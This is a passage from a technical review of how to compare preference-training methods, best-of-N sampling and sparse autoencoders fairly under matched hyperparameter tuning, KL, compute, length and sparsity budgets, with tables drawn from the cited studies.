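| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO trailed DPO by about ten points on both tasks. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right only about 70% of the time.

The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the ranking:

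| | Xu and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 34 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Chat, safety, programming | Summaries, chat |
| Pairs for DPO | Fixed set, or new pairs in rounds | New pairs throughout training |
| PPO settings varied | Batch size, rescaled advantages, moving reference, β | Learning rate, KL weight, output temperature |
| DPO settings varied | Batch size, β | Learning rate, KL weight, β |

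The choice of settings may be the most important difference. Spangher and colleagues tried as many combinations for PPO as for DPO, but PPO's third setting was the temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. They did not vary the three things that had rescued PPO on programming problems. On summaries, the best PPO run used the highest temperature they tried, so a wider range might have given a better result. They acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might get better results from it than their broad survey did.

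Their DPO was also nonstandard, because it collected new preference pairs from the model during training (online DPO). Xu and colleagues found that using new pairs raised DPO's chat score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing more than half of its gap to PPO, which scored 0.718. The settings also seem to mean something different in the two studies. Spangher and colleagues got their best DPO results on summaries with β at zero, which in the standard formula would make the loss constant, so the model would learn nothing.

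Model size could also matter. On the introductory programming problems, Xu and colleagues found that PPO was 0.6 points worse than the starting model at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points better at 13 billion and 5.8 better at 34 billion. A test on a 2-billion-parameter model may miss most of PPO's benefit. Task differences explain less, because both studies used the same helpful-and-harmless preference data and still disagreed.

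The dispute remains open because neither study varied the settings that matter most for both algorithms on the same model. How to account for training compute is also unresolved. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with a version of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO's accuracy on mathematics problems was 8.9 percentage points higher, but it used about eight times as many GPU-hours. Someone with a fixed amount of hardware could have used those extra hours for more DPO trials or a larger model.

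### Identical settings are not equal tuning

In a study released in March 2026 with a software framework called OXRL, Li took another approach to fairness and ran all algorithms on the same code, with the same models, optimizer and learning rate. The largest experiment compared 20 variants of preference training, including DPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Li trained each variant five times and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems.

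DPO averaged 49.8%, and no other variant was significantly better after correcting for 19 comparisons. The only significant difference was SimPO's score of 38.2%, 11.5 points lower than DPO's.

This is good evidence against large, dependable gains from changing the loss, but weaker evidence that the variants are equally good. The top variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference still missed the corrected threshold. A test that can't confirm a four-point gain could easily miss a real gain of one or two points, which is about the size often disputed in preference-training papers.

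SimPO's result also depends on how Li set it up. Li reports running each variant at its published default settings, but lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO, the same as for DPO. In the original SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues searched β values of 2.0 and 2.5. With γ at 0.5, Li's ratio γ/β was 5, whereas the best settings in the original paper had ratios between 0.12 and 0.8. This ratio is the difference in log-probability per token that the loss targets between the better and worse answers. At Li's settings, the target is for a typical token of the better answer to be about 150 times as likely as one of the worse answer, compared with at most about 2.2 times at the original paper's best settings.

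A β of 0.1 is ordinary for DPO but far outside the range that SimPO's developers used. Giving both methods the same β therefore did not tune them equally well, much as giving AdamW and Lion the same weight decay would have favoured AdamW. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes β and γ as very hard to set, and for that reason replaces both with one number calculated from the preference data before training.

The unusual β can't be the whole story, because SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same β and γ:

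| Model size | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 85.8% |

The figures for 1.5 billion parameters come from a separate set of three runs. The scores at 3 billion are low mostly because answers were in the wrong format. At 7 billion, Li used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA made little difference to either method at 3 billion parameters, so Li attributes the reversal to scale.

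However, SimPO's first place is fragile. It led DPO by 2 points when answers had to follow the expected format exactly, but when the scoring program accepted a number in any format, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%. The 7-billion-parameter result is also effectively from a single run per method, because Li found that the software fed in the data in the same order every time, making repeated runs identical. Li fixed this and reran the smaller models. The ranking held, but SimPO's score at 1.5 billion parameters fell by almost 5 points.

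The choice of test mattered even more. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the five methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.6 points of one another, and SimPO ranked second. Li concludes that changing the loss function matters far less than model size or the general type of training. The study offers little evidence about how much the loss function matters on other tasks or when each method is properly tuned.

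Li defends the shared defaults by arguing that many people use algorithms that way and that tuning 20 variants separately would take too much compute. The comparison is a sensible test for readers who want to know which method to run untuned, provided the defaults are the published ones.

### DPO's best settings change with the dataset

Published defaults would be a better basis for comparison if they worked equally well everywhere. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues tested this for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a grid of learning rates and β values, and scored them on eleven benchmarks.

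DPO's settings mattered more than the decision to use DPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations of β and learning rate were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, and a gap this size means the best version would beat the worst about 85% of the time. The best version gained only 176 points over the starting model, and the worst combinations fell below it. A new algorithm could therefore appear to beat DPO by a wide margin merely because the DPO baseline used a poor β and learning rate.

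Mahadik and colleagues tested whether good settings carry over from one preference dataset to another. They trained the models on Dolci and UltraFeedback using the same nine combinations of settings, then checked how the best combination on Dolci ranked on UltraFeedback. Their measure, regret, is 0 if that combination is also the best of the nine on UltraFeedback and 1 if it is the worst.

| Model size | Regret after copying settings from Dolci to UltraFeedback |
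|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 |

On the two largest models, the best settings for one dataset were the worst for the other. A team that tunes its own method on a new dataset but copies DPO's settings from an earlier paper may therefore be comparing against DPO near its worst. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest in the grid. Meng and colleagues also used UltraFeedback in their SimPO experiments, but with learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶. They used different models, so this is only weak evidence that their DPO baseline could have been stronger.

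Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes either. On chat benchmarks, the nine combinations ranked similarly across the two smallest models and across the three largest, but the rankings tended to reverse between the two groups. The best learning rate also depended on the benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, the best rate for chat was a fifth of the best rate for tests of knowledge and reasoning.

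These results come from one pair of datasets and one training run per combination, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. Several of the best values were also at the edge of the grid, so better values may lie just outside it. The study doesn't cover SimPO or PPO, whose settings might transfer better or worse.

Validation loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide to the right settings, though it takes little compute to measure. Choosing the combination of settings with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.53 over all benchmarks, roughly halfway between the best and the worst. Short training runs were a better guide. After about 30% of training, the ranking of combinations already resembled the final one at every model size, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the combination leading at that point also finished best, while copying the best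 settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst result of the nine.

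## How can a trained model be compared fairly with sampling many answers?

Preference training improves a model's answers by changing its weights. In best-of-N, a model writes N answers to a question with its weights unchanged, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes best-of-N as a frequent baseline for RLHF and says that chat products use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers.

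RLHF and best-of-N use compute at different times. RLHF needs a lot of it once, during training, and the trained model then writes one answer per question. Best-of-N skips that training but has to write and score N answers to every question for as long as the system is in use. Researchers can match the methods on KL divergence from the starting model, on compute per answer, or on total compute over the expected number of answers, and this choice can change which method wins.

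### The KL formula for best-of-N

Papers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N from a formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in units called nats. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, high values of u are more likely, and the probability density is N × uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-N answers, which gives the formula.

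This derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all N samples are the worse one. As N grows, the probability of returning the better answer rises from one half towards 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

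| N | KL from the formula | True KL with two equally likely answers | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 98% |

The last column shows the maximum rate at which the reward model can score the best-of-N answer above a single ordinary answer. This maximum is N/(N + 1), because the ordinary answer has a one in N + 1 chance of scoring highest among all N + 1 answers.

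If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate for long, open-ended answers at moderate N, but not for questions with one obvious reply. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a large error even when N was about 20. Because the formula can only overstate the divergence, this error can make a published comparison at equal KL understate how well best-of-N does, but not overstate it.

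### Equal KL or equal samples

The choice between matching KL and matching samples can reverse a ranking even when neither method involves training. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until an answer scores above a threshold. If a share w of answers passes, rewind-and-repeat needs 1/w samples on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w), and wins against an ordinary answer with probability 1 − w/2. These formulas give the following results when repeated answers are rare:

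| Method | Average samples | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same number of samples | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same KL | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |

Rewind-and-repeat performs better than best-of-N when both use the same number of samples, but best-of-N performs better when both have the same KL divergence from the original model. The number of samples matters more when hardware is limited. KL matters more when the goal includes keeping the model's other abilities intact, since a small divergence means the model still behaves much as it did before.

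### When training becomes cheaper than sampling

Matching total compute requires an estimate of how many answers the system will give. Training is cheaper than best-of-N once the number of answers exceeds

training compute ÷ (compute per best-of-N answer − compute per answer from the trained model).

Suppose the model and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters and answers are 500 tokens long. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, writing an answer takes 8 trillion FLOPs, and scoring it takes another 8 trillion. Best-of-N therefore uses 16 trillion FLOPs for each of its N samples, while the trained model uses 8 trillion per question.

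Suppose also that PPO trains on 100,000 answers, using each one once. The model writes each answer, and then the reward model, the starting model and the critic each read it, which takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token in total. Updating the model and the critic takes another 12. That makes 80 trillion FLOPs per training answer and 8 million trillion for the whole run. Both methods need a reward model, so the compute for training it cancels out.

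| N | Best-of-N compute per question, trillions of FLOPs | Answers after which PPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 143,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 32,000 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 7,900 |

A service that answers a million questions a day would pass all three break-even points on its first day, but the experiments in a research paper usually stay far below them. On the 805 questions of the AlpacaEval 2 test, best-of-16 would use less than 3% of the compute of the PPO run. Best-of-N can therefore use very little compute in an experiment but a great deal in a product.

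The result also depends on what counts as training. If the team tried 27 combinations of PPO settings, as Spangher and colleagues did, and counted all 27 runs, the break-even point for N = 16 would rise from 32,000 answers to about 870,000. The calculation covers only compute, so it is enough to choose between the methods only if their answers are about equally good. Customers who can use a model only through a company's interface may have to sample many answers because they can't retrain the model.

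### Reward–KL curves

To compare methods on KL, researchers treat KL as the budget and plot each trained model's average reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) drew such curves in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, for a small language model trained to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure it exactly. Their 22 training runs included PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats and DPO with four values of β from 0.05 to 5, and they tested each model every 100 steps.

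DPO had the highest reward at every KL value. It beat PPO even when PPO trained directly on the true reward, which DPO was not trained on. The advantage can't come from DPO moving further from the starting model, since the curves compare the methods at equal KL. It could still come from poorly chosen PPO settings, since later studies showed that settings can greatly affect PPO's results. The task was also far simpler than making a chat model helpful or safe.

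In their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with best-of-128 without matching KL. They chose 128 because larger values brought no further gain. DPO did about as well or better with one answer per question instead of 128. This is good evidence that DPO needs less compute to run for similar results, but it doesn't show which method stayed closer to the starting model.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

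Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether KL is a fair common scale for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the true judge's score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results well:

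best-of-N: true score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the smaller reward model. Both scores rise and then fall, because the language model increasingly exploits the smaller model's mistakes. The best-of-N score peaks at d = a/(2b) and the PPO score at d = e^(a/b − 1). At the same KL value, one method's score may therefore still be rising while the other's is falling.

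PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N to improve the true score, and it also reached a much higher KL before the score began to fall. Best-of-N picks among answers from the starting model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. PPO changes the model at every step, and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of these changes are unrelated to the reward, so they increase KL without improving the answers.

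Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike when plotted against the smaller reward model's score, where PPO eventually reached a higher true score. A comparison at the same low KL would have favoured best-of-N, while a comparison of their peaks would have favoured PPO. The PPO settings were mostly defaults, so the exact gap may differ in other set-ups.

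Comparing methods at equal KL is still reasonable when the goal is to limit how far a model drifts. Lambert also considers KL comparisons between best-of-N and PPO valid in some contexts. But equal drift does not necessarily mean that the methods required equal effort.

The amount of preference data limits how much KL is worth using. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and found that the true gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model. Multiplying M by a thousand raises log M by only 6.9 nats. Comparing two methods at equal KL is therefore unfair if their reward models were trained on different amounts of data. At a KL far above log M, the test mostly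 measures how much each method exploits the reward model's errors.

### Answer length as a hidden budget

A trained model may write one answer where best-of-N writes sixteen, but its answer is often longer. Longer answers take more compute and tend to score better with reward models and with language models acting as judges. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. It trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets: WebGPT (questions that need long answers), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations).

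They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the starting model with the PPO model within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates below are against the starting model, judged by a panel of simulated annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
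| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain disappeared when answers of equal length were compared. This estimate is uncertain because few of the PPO model's answers were as short as the starting model's. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, 15% of the gain remained. On Stack, about half of the gain remained, possibly because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

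Length alone doesn't explain the win rates, however. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. PPO with the length-only reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56% of the time, so the training must have changed something besides length. They suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, which meant the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

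Researchers can correct for length when they score answers, either by comparing answers of similar length, as in this study, or by adjusting statistically, as in the AlpacaEval 2 results for SimPO. They can also correct for length during training, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and related methods, found this less effective against over-optimization. The correction changed how win rate varied with KL, yet performance still declined at high KL, perhaps even more than without it.

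A comparison based on compute per answer should count tokens, not answers. On WebGPT, one answer from the PPO model used as many tokens as 2.3 answers from the starting model. Adjusting the score for length does not correct for this difference in compute.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

The same problem arises with models trained on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A common score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. According to Tu and colleagues, papers often report pass@k at a large k for the trained model but only pass@1 or pass@5 for its base model. A base model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so such a comparison can show a large gain that comes only from the extra attempts.

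Tu and colleagues cite studies in which the gap between base and trained models narrowed or closed when both had the same number of attempts. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. They also cite contrary evidence, including long training runs that reportedly produced solutions the base model never reached, however many times it was sampled. Settling this question requires equal attempts, but pass@k is a limited guide to practical use because it counts a success if any attempt is correct, while a user needs some way to tell which one is.

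Their own measurements test only whether published scores of trained models can be reproduced under one standard procedure. They averaged 32 single attempts per problem and used the same checking program for every model. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a published 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%, but DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. The published scores had used different prompts, averaging methods and numbers of attempts, so the drops don't measure the effect of the number of attempts alone. Random variation alone can move scores on such small tests by 3 to 5 points.

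Training can also change how many questions a model tries to answer. In a test of factual knowledge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both models answered, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. If only correct answers counted, the trained model would gain points from its extra guesses and lose none for its extra mistakes. Tu and colleagues therefore want papers to report unanswered questions separately, along with a curve of accuracy against k for both models.

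### Debate at equal tokens

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Comparing the result with a single answer gives debate a much larger budget. Suppose three copies each write a 400-token answer in each of three rounds, for a total of nine answers, or 3,600 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each copy also reads the other two copies' latest answers, which adds 4,800 tokens. If tokens read count the same as tokens written, the debate uses as many tokens as 21 separate answers.

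A fair baseline is one model that writes 9 answers, or 21 if reading counts toward the budget, and returns the most common one. A debate that beats a single answer but not this baseline has gained nothing from the exchange of arguments. *Sample More, Reflect Less* gives reason to suspect that this happens, because it found that self-correction lost to repeated sampling at equal tokens. Debate resembles self-correction because the model revises earlier answers, but reading other copies' answers might help more than rereading its own, so only a direct test at equal tokens can show whether debate beats the baseline.

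### A larger N can lower quality

A larger budget can make best-of-N perform worse, although matching budgets usually means raising the smaller one on the assumption that this can't hurt. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested three small models on the school-level mathematics problems of GSM8K, using two reward models to pick the answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when N goes from 1 to 256.

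| Reward model | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (weaker) | +4.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Skywork (stronger) | +23.7 | +15.9 | +3.1 |

With the weaker reward model, the score of the chosen answer kept rising with N while accuracy eventually fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, no tested value of N beat a single answer. If a paper compared a trained version of that model with best-of-256 using the weaker reward model, the trained version would appear 1.5 points better even if the training had changed nothing.

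Best-of-N should therefore be allowed to use any N up to the shared limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied another remedy, introduced by other researchers, that chooses among the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. This reduced the damage from a poor reward model.

Choosing N is a form of tuning, so it needs data separate from the final test, and it is easy to get wrong. Schweisthal and colleagues simulated a developer who has only one graded answer for each of 3,973 problems. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker reward model, picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful choice in 73% of simulations. Requiring strong statistical evidence of an improvement before raising N above 1 cut this to 14%. Where a large N did help, the more cautious rule gained less accuracy, averaging 4.0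 points instead of 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B.

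## At what sparsity and compute should sparse autoencoders be compared?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have unequal budgets in at least three ways. One may use more features on each input (a higher L0), have a larger dictionary of features (a greater width), or need more compute. Any of these can raise its scores, and researchers usually match only one or two.

### How an SAE works

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. The input x is the list of activations at one point in a language model, such as 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active:

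f = ReLU(W_enc × (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = W_dec × f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern of activations that the feature adds. The non-zero entries in f are the active features that L0 counts. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

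loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes feature strengths towards zero, so a larger λ usually means a lower L0. Researchers can't set L0 directly in this design, so they choose λ, train the SAE and then measure L0.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate features that are present. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is one half. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest encoder outputs for each input and set the rest to zero, so L0 is almost exactly k.

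### Why a score means little without L0

A higher L0 makes reconstruction easier. Any combination of 20 features is also a combination of 100 features in which 80 have a strength of zero, so allowing more features can't make the best reconstruction worse.

Other scores can get worse as L0 rises. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of the features well. Recovery precision is the share of those 22 whose direction closely matches a direction in the SAE's dictionary (cosine similarity of at least 0.90). Each row of the table averages three training runs.

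| Design | L0 | Reconstruction error | Recovery precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| L1 penalty | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1 penalty | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1 penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

Lowering L0 from 14.7 to 4.4 in the L1 design raised recovery precision from 0.15 to 0.77 but more than quadrupled the reconstruction error. Comparing the L1 design at an L0 of 4.4 with TopK at 9.0 would therefore show a 54-point lead in precision for L1. If L1 were compared at 14.7 with TopK at 4.0, it would have less than a third of TopK's reconstruction error.

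Both of these leads disappear when the two designs are compared at similar L0. At an L0 near 4, TopK is better on both measures, with a precision of 1.00 against 0.77. At L0 values from about 9 to 15, the two designs have nearly the same precision, but TopK's reconstruction error is five to ten times smaller.

Even in the comparison near 4 features, the L1 design used slightly more features (4.4) than TopK (4.0). If the L1 design's precision had kept rising at the rate it did between 7.9 and 4.4 features, it would have been about 6 points higher at 4.0. The mismatch may therefore account for about a quarter of TopK's 23-point lead.

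The effect of L0 on precision may also be less stable than it appears in the table. Bal later retrained two of the TopK SAEs using a procedure that gives identical results on every run. The SAE with k = 4 again recovered all 22 features. The SAE with k = 13 recovered 18, whereas a precision of 0.11 corresponds to two or three. Recovery is also a limited test because it checks only directions. Two of the 22 features recovered at k = 4 never became active when the true feature was present.

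### Eight designs at one L0

L0 can vary far more between designs than it did in the toy model. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 features, on OthelloGPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. At each design's default hyperparameters, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, a 56-fold difference.

Cao and colleagues therefore chose a common L0. For each of the eight SAE designs, they first found the configuration in a grid with the best average of four quality scores. The mean L0 of these eight configurations was 219. They then selected each design's configuration with the L0 closest to 219, regardless of its score. The eight selected SAEs had L0 values from 184 to 260.

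Cao and colleagues used these SAEs to detect illegal moves from changes in the model's activations. The Gated SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, did best. With it, the detector scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% without an SAE. Unequal sparsity is now a poor explanation for the differences between designs, but the SAEs still differed in other ways. Their scores for how well the features could be used to rebuild the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Other researchers had also trained five of the SAEs earlier on unscaled activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones.

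### Equal compute or equal width

A Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, which removes most of the shrinkage in the strength estimates. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much compute as training a standard SAE of the same width, because the decoder runs twice at each step.

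Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with standard SAEs, giving the standard ones 50% more features to match training compute. They varied the sparsity penalty's weight, λ, for both designs and plotted loss recovered against L0, the average number of active features. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that is all zeros. The Gated SAE had the better curve at every site they tested in three language models, and it needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction.

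This matching, if anything, favoured the standard SAE. More features usually improve reconstruction, so the Gated SAE would probably have reconstructed better at equal width too. Total training time also rises by much less than 50%, because much of that time is spent producing the activations or reading them from disk. The result is good evidence that the Gated SAE reconstructs better, but weaker evidence about interpretability. In a small blind study, human raters found the two designs' features similarly interpretable, and their ratings didn't establish which was better.

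Matching compute and matching width can also give opposite results. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router sends each input to one of them. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate the training compute for each activation as

12 × activation size × total features ÷ number of experts,

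where a TopK SAE counts as having one expert. They compared the two designs on GPT-2 Small at L0 values from 8 to 128. The table shows one example of each kind of comparison.

| | TopK | Switch, equal FLOPs (8 experts) | Switch, equal width (16 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total features | 24,576 | 196,608 | 24,576 |
| Features per expert | – | 24,576 | 1,536 |
| Training FLOPs per activation | 226 million | 226 million | 14 million |
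| Reconstruction at equal L0 | – | better than TopK | worse than TopK |

Mudide and colleagues attribute the loss at equal width to duplicate features. When a feature is useful to several experts, each of them has to learn its own copy. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of features had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs.

A Switch SAE can do slightly or much worse than a TopK SAE, depending on where in the model the activations come from. With 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE explained 95.5% of the variation in the activations and a TopK SAE explained 96.1%. But on the output of one feed-forward block in GPT-2, a smaller model, loss recovered was 70% for Switch and 89% for TopK.

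The opposite happened with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers of a model at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs for each layer with the same total number of features. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as many training FLOPs to reach the same loss.

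Comparing SAEs at equal compute is more useful to a team that is short of hardware, while comparing them at equal width is more useful to people who must store, label and search the features. The Switch SAE that won at equal FLOPs had eight times as many features. Even a low L0 doesn't make a very wide dictionary easy to interpret. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would have a separate feature for each possible input, so the features would explain nothing.

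### More compute for each input

A standard SAE calculates its features in a single pass through the encoder. Sparse coding, an older method, instead runs an optimisation for each input to find the best few features and their strengths. The accuracy an SAE loses by using a single pass is called the amortisation gap.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero if there are more true features than activations, two or more features can be present at once, and an ideal method could still recover them. Before the ReLU step, the encoder's outputs are linear functions of the same few activations, so the encoder can't adjust them independently. It therefore can't produce the right output for every combination of features. The theorem doesn't show how large the gap is in a real model.

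One experiment compared encoding methods on synthetic data with 16 true features and 8 activations. When the methods were given the correct dictionary, a small neural network with a hidden layer was nearly 10% more accurate than a standard encoder, and sparse coding, which optimises the feature values for each input, was more accurate still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat all the others by more than 10%. It also matched the true features better than the sparse autoencoder did at each L0 (the number of active features), so its lead didn't depend on using more features.

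In another test, where the networks learned from the true feature strengths, they overtook the standard encoder only after a certain amount of total training compute, so the standard encoder would have been the better choice on a smaller budget.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared three methods on GPT-2 Small, giving each a dictionary of 16,896 features and the same λ. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict where that feature is active.

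| Encoder | L0 | Reconstruction error | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 35.7 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Optimisation for each input | 18.6 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

The methods used the same λ but did not have the same L0. This difference can't explain the network's better reconstruction, because the network used fewer features than the standard SAE. The optimisation method's higher error is hard to judge, because that method used only about half as many features and O'Neill and colleagues say their version of it was poorly tuned.

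Counting the encoder and decoder together, the network had about six times as many weights as the standard SAE, so it also needed roughly six times as much compute for each activation. A comparison at equal compute, like the one for Gated SAEs, would give the standard SAE a dictionary about six times as large. The network's higher interpretability score is promising, but it may partly reflect its extra compute.

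In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the amortisation gap at equal L0. They trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, then kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the encoder's feature strengths with optimised ones. Both methods used 60 features per input. With a dictionary of 3,072 features, optimisation raised the average correlation between estimated and true feature strengths from 0.862 to 0.947. With 12,288 features, the SAE had learned very few of the true directions, and the correlation stayed at 0.023. Extra compute per input therefore helped only when the dictionary was already good.

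Their own method, ConSDL, optimises for each input during training too, to try to learn a better dictionary. They compared it with six SAE designs on two language models and two image models, at L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128. For the main test, consistency, they trained each SAE three times with different random starting values and measured how closely the features agreed in direction and in strength across inputs. In the table, the consistency scores are averages over all four models, and the compute is for the largest dictionary on the language model Pythia-160M.

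| Method | Consistency of directions | Consistency of strengths | Training FLOPs per token | FLOPs per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.74 | 0.66 | 113 million | 19 million |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 113 million | 19 million |
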